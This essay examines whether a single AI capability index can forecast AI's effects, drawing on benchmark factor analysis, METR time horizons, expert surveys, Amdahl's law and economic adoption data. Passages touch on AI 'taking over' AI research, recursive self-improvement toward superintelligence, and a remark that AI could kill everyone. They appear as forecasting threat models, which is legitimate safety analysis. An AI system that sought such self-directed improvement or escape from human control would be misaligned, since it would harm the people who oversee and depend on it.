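A strong general factor can coexist with a jagged profile, because the factor describes how models differ from each other and jaggedness describes how they differ from people. Suppose every model is very good at mathematics and very bad at remembering what happened last week, and newer models are slightly better at both. Scores on the two abilities would be positively correlated, but every model would still be jagged. A test on which every model scores zero doesn't affect the factor, because scores that don't vary can't correlate with anything. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage in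 Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, so a factor analysis of those two models would miss their most serious weakness.

### Whether the scale includes inventing

According to Artificial Analysis's *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, the version of its index that ranked GPT-6 Astra in September combined nine tests. They cover professional tasks, banking procedures, command-line work, scientific programming, hard academic questions, graduate-level science, physics problems, factual knowledge and reasoning over long documents. In every test, someone other than the AI has set the task. CritPt, the physics test, is probably the closest to research, but the people who wrote its problems already know the answers.

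In an exploratory three-factor analysis, Zhu found that, after removing the time trend, CritPt loaded almost entirely on a different factor from the tests of practical work. But the factors still correlated at about 0.7, and Zhu's criteria did not support using three, so this is only weak evidence that research ability is partly separate.

A scale could help predict how inventive a model is without testing inventiveness directly. If inventiveness correlated with the other abilities at 0.79, as the benchmarks do with each other, the model at the top of the index would be a strong candidate for the best inventor. Nobody has measured that correlation, and the closest evidence is discouraging. Schapiro and colleagues found that more capable models were only slightly better at research ideas and gave less varied answers. The positive correlation among abilities does not extend to variety, which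 matters in a search for new ideas.

Specialised systems are an even clearer problem for a single scale. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. AlphaFold could not be given most of the tests, yet it contributed more to science than many models that could.

Adding one good test of inventing would not necessarily make a single scale reflect inventiveness. A general factor gives the most weight to tests whose scores correlate most strongly with the others. If inventing scores were unrelated to the other scores, principal component analysis would give the inventing test a weight of about zero, and Epoch's method would give it a slope of about zero, so a model's score on it would have almost no effect on its estimated capability. The best inventor among AI systems could then be anywhere on the scale. Researchers would have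 to report the inventing score separately to identify it.

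## Whether one scale is a sound basis for forecasting AI's impact

If the best inventor among AI systems could be anywhere on a capability index, the index may be a poor guide to what AI will do for science. People still use such scales to forecast AI's effects, and their reasoning has four premises:

1. One scale can rank AI systems and people by how capable they are.
2. A system's rank predicts how well it will do on tasks outside the tests, including inventing.
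3. The best systems will keep moving up the scale at a predictable rate.
4. As a system performs better, its effect on the world grows to match.

Together, the four premises would imply that anyone can tell when AI will have a given effect by extending the trend. The argument needs all four to be true. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 41% (0.8<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.41).

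### Whether "smarter than humans" means anything

Kevin Kelly, who helped to found the magazine *Wired*, rejects the first premise. In *The AI Cargo Cult* (Kelly, 2017), he calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. He argues that if it had only one, zoologists could rank animals as different as parrots, octopuses, squirrels and gorillas, but they have many measures of animal thinking and no overall one. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly expects AI systems to exceed people in many dimensions, but he thinks no single system will do everything better, just as no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

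The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) made a narrower objection in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom uses equations for the growth of intelligence to argue that AI will pass quickly from human to superhuman level. Davis accepts that treating intelligence as a single quantity can be a convenient simplification, but thinks Bostrom's argument depends on it. Processing speed and memory can be measured, but nobody knows how they relate to intelligence. Speed alone only saves time, since a machine can do anything that one ten times as fast can do if it is given ten times as long.

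The website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* responds to Davis by name. Its page *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* answers no, and grants that capabilities can plateau and that more intelligence may not always bring more power. But it argues that people far outdo chimpanzees even though animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, and that AI could have odd limitations and still outdo people by a similar margin.

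In *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, Daniel Reeves compares the dispute to one about size. He takes the comparison from *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a parody by Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) that pretends to prove that no machine can ever be larger than a human. One of its arguments is that "human-level largeness" is undefined, since it could mean height, weight, volume or "the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height". On this argument, any machine will be larger than people on some measures and smaller on others.

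The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, also likes this parody. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that although it may be unclear whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, a jumbo jet certainly is. Similarly, it is pointless to argue over whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but he was definitely smarter than a tree shrew.

The parody is a good answer to Kelly's claim that the phrase has no meaning, but it doesn't show that AI will exceed people in the way that a jumbo jet does. A jet is longer, wider, taller and heavier than a person, so nobody has to decide how much each measurement counts. The AI systems of 2026 have uneven abilities and are more like the snake, so their rank against people depends on how much each ability counts.

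#### Whether a few decisive tasks are enough

Reeves's second reply does not rely on a ranking. People can irrigate deserts and eradicate diseases, and he worries about AI acquiring that kind of ability to reshape the world. Chimpanzees may be better than people at a few specific things, but this no longer matters.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two prominent sceptics of fast change, argue in Knight Columbia's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the important property is power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, and that intelligence is the wrong thing to measure. Davis also separates intelligence from power. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare to people as people compare to mice. Davis asks whether the comparison might instead be between elephants and mice, since elephants have far bigger brains than mice but have never built a civilisation.

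AI could have an enormous impact without outranking people overall if it were better than people at a few important enough tasks. A commenter on AI Impacts' survey of researchers argued that AI could even kill everyone before it could do every human task. The AI Futures Project's main candidate for such a task is AI research, because developers could use an AI that excelled at research to fix its other weaknesses.

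"A few tasks" can be misleading, though, because AI research includes choosing experiments, interpreting odd results and knowing when to give up. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who helped Reeves with his argument, still thinks every AI will have some weaknesses that look very dumb to people. An AI could learn to avoid many of them, as people turn on the light when they enter a dark room. But he expects a system that attempts something really big to have trouble with the things it does very badly. That could delay an uneven AI, but he thinks the risks of AI remain, in a stranger form than people usually imagine.

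The first premise is therefore too strong. A forecaster can still defend a forecast of large impact without it, but has to specify which abilities the forecast is about.

### Whether a high rank carries over to untested tasks

Mathematics provides the best evidence for the second premise. Todd (2026) scores his own and others' forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. The best score on the FrontierMath benchmark then rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% in September 2026, and OpenAI published its computer-checked Navier–Stokes proof that month. In mathematics, scores on problems with known answers predicted discovery better than he had expected.

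The evidence from AI research is less encouraging. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, leading AI agents carried out open-ended AI research and wrote papers about it, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. Reviewers at the top AI conferences reject most human papers too, so these rejections don't show that the agents are worse than the average researcher. They do suggest that excellent scores in mathematics and programming do not yet carry over to research in which the agent has to decide what is worth doing.

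Some tasks also have a ceiling, above which more intelligence makes no difference. For example, nobody can correctly predict the toss of a fair coin more than half the time on average, however intelligent they are. Narayanan and Kapoor think that elections and other political events are partly like this, and they predict that AI will not forecast them meaningfully better than teams of trained people with simple tools. The AI Futures Project agrees that ceilings exist but sees no reason to put them at the human level. Someone in 1980 might have thought that professional pundits had reached the limit, and someone in 2010 might have thought the same of the best individual forecasters, but both were later surpassed. This is a good argument that people have not reached the ceiling, but it doesn't show how much better forecasts could get.

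Even when performance on a real task rises with a scale, the improvement per point can change. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used Epoch's Capabilities Index to predict when AI could replace the human researchers at an AI company. They concluded that each recent point on the index had added more to the speed of research than earlier points had, so they had to extrapolate the growing value of a point as well as the number of points. Their forecast was July or December 2027, depending on what they assumed about how much AI had helped a year earlier. Much of that forecast therefore comes from a second measurement, of how much AI speeds up research.

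### How the question changes the date

Forecasts of when AI will match people depend heavily on how the match is described. The clearest demonstration, now mainly of historical interest, is AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), conducted in October 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Some of them estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while others estimated when machines would be able to do so for every occupation. Both questions were about what would be possible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

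The combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. Perhaps "task" makes people think of something short with a clear end, while "occupation" reminds them of everything that connects the tasks, such as noticing what needs doing next. If so, a forecast about inventing would probably resemble the one about occupations.

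The 2022 survey had put these dates at 2060 and 2164, so they came forward by 13 and 48 years in fourteen months. AI Impacts notes that individual researchers also disagreed a lot. The release of ChatGPT between the two surveys could explain some of the change, but the estimates were not very firm if one product could move them by decades.

The forecast also depends on how analysts combine the survey answers. Each researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts must fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Both steps require judgement. As a simpler example, suppose five people expect AI to match humans in 2030, 2035, 2050, 2150 and 2300. The middle answer is 2050, but the average of the same five answers is 2113.

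Todd reports that over 1,000 AI researchers answered a similar survey in December 2024. Their median estimate for when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came in September 2026, so the researchers' estimate was off by about 28 years on a question within their own expertise.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, October 2026) compared the American public's expectations of AI with those of staff at Anthropic, which published the research. 39% of US adults and 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. The staff see new models first, but they also work for a company that benefits if people believe in rapid progress.

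The public's two answers are consistent only if people think a machine could make a great discovery and still be unable to do most of an ordinary job. That view is coherent, and AlphaFold is an example of such a machine. A forecast based on one scale rules this out, because it places a Nobel-level discovery far above ordinary office work and so implies that a machine capable of the first could also do the second.

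### Whether the trend will continue

Forecasters who want a more concrete measure than an index often use time horizons, developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete various software tasks, then finds the length of task that an AI completes with a given reliability, such as 50% or 80%.

Time horizons have grown exponentially, but at a changing rate. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Over two years, the slowest of these rates would multiply the horizon by 11 and the fastest by 42. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimated that the doubling time had fallen to four months (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*), which would multiply the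 horizon by 64 in two years.

Forecasters also have to decide how long a horizon an AI would need. The AI Futures Project defines an Automated Coder as AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo first thought this would require an 80% horizon of three years, but in April he lowered the figure to one year because a new model had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

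By August the group preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. The simple version, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe, assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. If programmers now work *u* times as fast with AI, and an Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20, the number of doublings still needed is

log<sub>2</sub>((20 − 1) / (u − 1))

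Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed-up of 2 and a doubling time of five months. These give 4.2 doublings over 21 months, and so a date of May 2028. But the date depends on the present speed-up, and the evidence on that varied widely.

| Evidence on the present speed-up | Speed-up | Doublings needed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's study, low estimate | 1.04 | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
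| METR's study, high estimate | 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| Kokotajlo's own estimate | 2 | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Survey of Anthropic's staff | 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |

METR thought its own figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff probably overestimate the help they get. Nobody has a good measurement of how much AI helps now, so the forecast ranges over two and a half years even without any disagreement about the future.

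In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of reaching that factor by November was less than 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model. They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on the best human ones working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

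They were right to change their forecast when the evidence changed. But the METR report was their largest single reason, and a much lower figure, still within METR's own range, would reverse much of that change.

#### How well trends have predicted so far

People who bet against the trend have mostly done badly. Todd found that superforecasters, who have the best records on political questions, underestimated AI progress the most over 18 months, along with the general public. Most forecasters on the panel he joined expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it got there in April. (That is far longer than the 70 minutes that Huxiu reported for GPT-6 Astra in September, so horizons must vary a lot between models or between sets of tasks.)

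Todd blames part of his error on how he read benchmark scores. He had treated a rise from 2% to 4% as similar to one from 10% to 12%, but it doubles the odds of a correct answer, which makes it nearly as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

The AI Futures Project erred in the other direction. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, describes AI automating programming and then reaching superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, and the group later raised this estimate to 70–90%. That is a good record for such a bold forecast, but it covers only the part of the scenario before AI takes over AI research, and the most dramatic predictions come after that.

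These forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. In September, Amodei (2026) said in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow down. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The measures so far are small compared with the trend. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by six weeks, but Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that this postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research continues. Making every company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two months.

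### Whether better performance turns into impact

The AI Futures Project and its critics disagree most in practice about the fourth premise. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and consider AI transformative, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects more than its capabilities will. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well find promising drugs faster, but each drug must still go through clinical trials, which take years. They think discussion too often ends there, and they want to know whether simulations or better regulation could speed up testing.

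The AI Futures Project replies that the most cautious organisations don't determine how quickly AI has an impact. Hospitals were slow to buy specialised prediction software, but in one study 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. Adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces is enough for the project's argument. AI companies face few obstacles to using their own models, and a superintelligence could later help remove obstacles elsewhere.

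Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because mistakes on real roads are dangerous, so developers had to go slowly. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay came from how much data the machines needed. That answer is fair for driving but applies less well to drug trials, which take a long time because patients' bodies take a long time to respond. Kelly calls the neglect of such delays "thinkism". Thinking harder can't speed up a cell's metabolism, and physicists a thousand times smarter would still need a particle collider.

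#### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Suppose AI speeds up a fraction *f* of a project by a factor of *s* and leaves the rest alone. If the steps have to happen one after another, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Take a ten-year research project in which people spend six years on reading, analysis and design, and four years waiting for experiments. If AI does the first part a hundred times faster, those six years shrink to about three weeks, but the project still takes just over four years, which makes it about 2.5 times faster overall.

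| What changes | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 60% of the work becomes 100 times faster | 2.46 |
| 60% of the work becomes instant | 2.5 |
| 60% becomes 100 times faster, and the experiments take half as long | 4.9 |
| 90% of the work becomes 100 times faster | 9.2 |

An infinitely fast thinker is barely better than one sped up a hundredfold. Halving the experiments helps much more, which supports Kapoor and colleagues' interest in reforming trials. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and five years leaves little time for ordinary trials.

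The same formula helps reconcile two results that seem to conflict. If AI speeds up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, it must be doing at least 41% of the work that sets the pace, even if it does that part instantly (1 − 1/1.7 ≈ 0.41). People could still be doing most of the rest, including the open-ended work on which AI agents failed to satisfy Kapoor and colleagues' reviewers. The formula also shows why Lifland, Halstead and colleagues consider speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 much more important than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. AI research also needs computing power, and faster employees would often have to wait for it.

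Amdahl's law has limits as a forecast. It assumes that the project has the same steps as before, but an AI could make some experiments unnecessary or reach the same result in a different way. It also measures how long one project takes, but a company with enough money could run a hundred such projects at once.

#### What has happened in the economy

The economic data so far suggest that AI's impact lags well behind its performance. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Of their firms, 69% had adopted AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. In July, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, saw no significant effect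 of AI on the US labour market (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*).

According to Todd's review, most forecasters underestimated progress in AI but correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. If performance turned directly into impact, forecasters who underestimated performance so badly should have underestimated impact too.

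This is good evidence about the short run, but weaker evidence about AI that could replace researchers, because no company has had such a system. Superforecasters expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had already reached $100 billion by July. That is less than 0.1% of the world's output, so it could double several times before it stood out in economic statistics.

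Anthropic's staff expect AI to have bigger effects than the public does, and the main reason seems to be that they expect AI to be more capable. Sacher and colleagues found that in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. By contrast, specialists such as Kapoor and the AI Futures Project could agree on next year's benchmark scores and still make very different forecasts for medicine.

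### What forecasters could measure instead

No measurement covers everything from a model's abilities to its effect on the economy, so the best choice depends on the forecast.

| Measure | What it forecasts well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A single index | Which models will do better on more tests of the same kind | Inventing, and weaknesses that all models share |
| An ability profile | Where a system is likely to fail | How soon a gap will close, and how much it matters |
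| The length of tasks AI can complete | How much programming agents can do unsupervised | Work with no clear end or no way to check it |
| How much AI speeds up AI research | How fast AI itself will improve in the next year or two | Effects outside AI companies |
| Adoption data | Jobs and productivity in the near future | Sudden changes, and what happens inside a few companies |

An employer in 2025 could have seen from an ability profile, such as the ten scores of Hendrycks and colleagues, that GPT-5 could not learn a job over several weeks. Easwaran approves of Amodei's avoiding the term AGI and preferring to name the capabilities that concern him, which gives a profile in words. But using a profile requires a theory of which abilities a job needs, and nobody has a reliable one for inventing.

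Task length is easier to understand than an index because everyone knows what a day's work is. Its main flaw is that it is hard to apply at the top of the range. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead doubt that any finite task length corresponds to replacing programmers altogether. Great inventions are even harder to place on the scale. Einstein's work on general relativity took about eight years, but an AI that could complete eight-year programming projects would not necessarily have had his ideas.

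Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research comes closest to tracking the mechanism that worries the AI Futures Project. It combines the effect of AI's inventiveness in that field with everything else AI contributes there. But much of the evidence consists of employees' guesses about their own work, and the gap between METR's study and Anthropic's survey shows how unreliable these can be. Adoption data are the most solid of the five but also the slowest, and we can learn very little about what a better system would do from executives who use AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

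### What an inventive but uneven AI would do

If an AI were as inventive as the best human scientists but could not manage a calendar or remember last month's work, a single index might rank it below a reliable office assistant, even though it could have a far greater impact. Only one person has to discover a new drug or a better battery, and then everybody else can use it. An inventor's impact therefore depends on their best ideas, and a low average quality does little harm if someone can pick out the best ones.

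Such an AI would have its earliest effects where ideas are scarce and testing them takes little time or money, as in mathematics, software and AI design. In medicine, its drugs would have to go through the same trials as any others, but better ideas could raise the share that succeed, which Amdahl's law doesn't account for. Suppose one in ten of the drugs that enter trials succeeds. An AI with ideas good enough to raise that to three in ten would triple the number of new drugs without shortening any trial, whereas faster paperwork alone would leave the success rate unchanged.

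The opposite profile is just as possible. An AI that did every routine task reliably but never had an original idea could transform office work and the economy, but it would speed up science only as far as routine work had been holding it back. A forecast based on one scale treats these two systems as differing only in level, although the inventive one would mostly change what people know and the reliable one would mostly change the work they are paid to do.

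How long the unevenness lasts depends mostly on whether AI becomes inventive at AI research. If it does, developers can use it to work on its own weaknesses, and the gap between the two profiles may close quickly, as the AI Futures Project expects. If AI remains weak at open-ended research, as Kapoor and colleagues' first results suggest, people will keep choosing the problems, and progress will be limited by how fast they can choose them.
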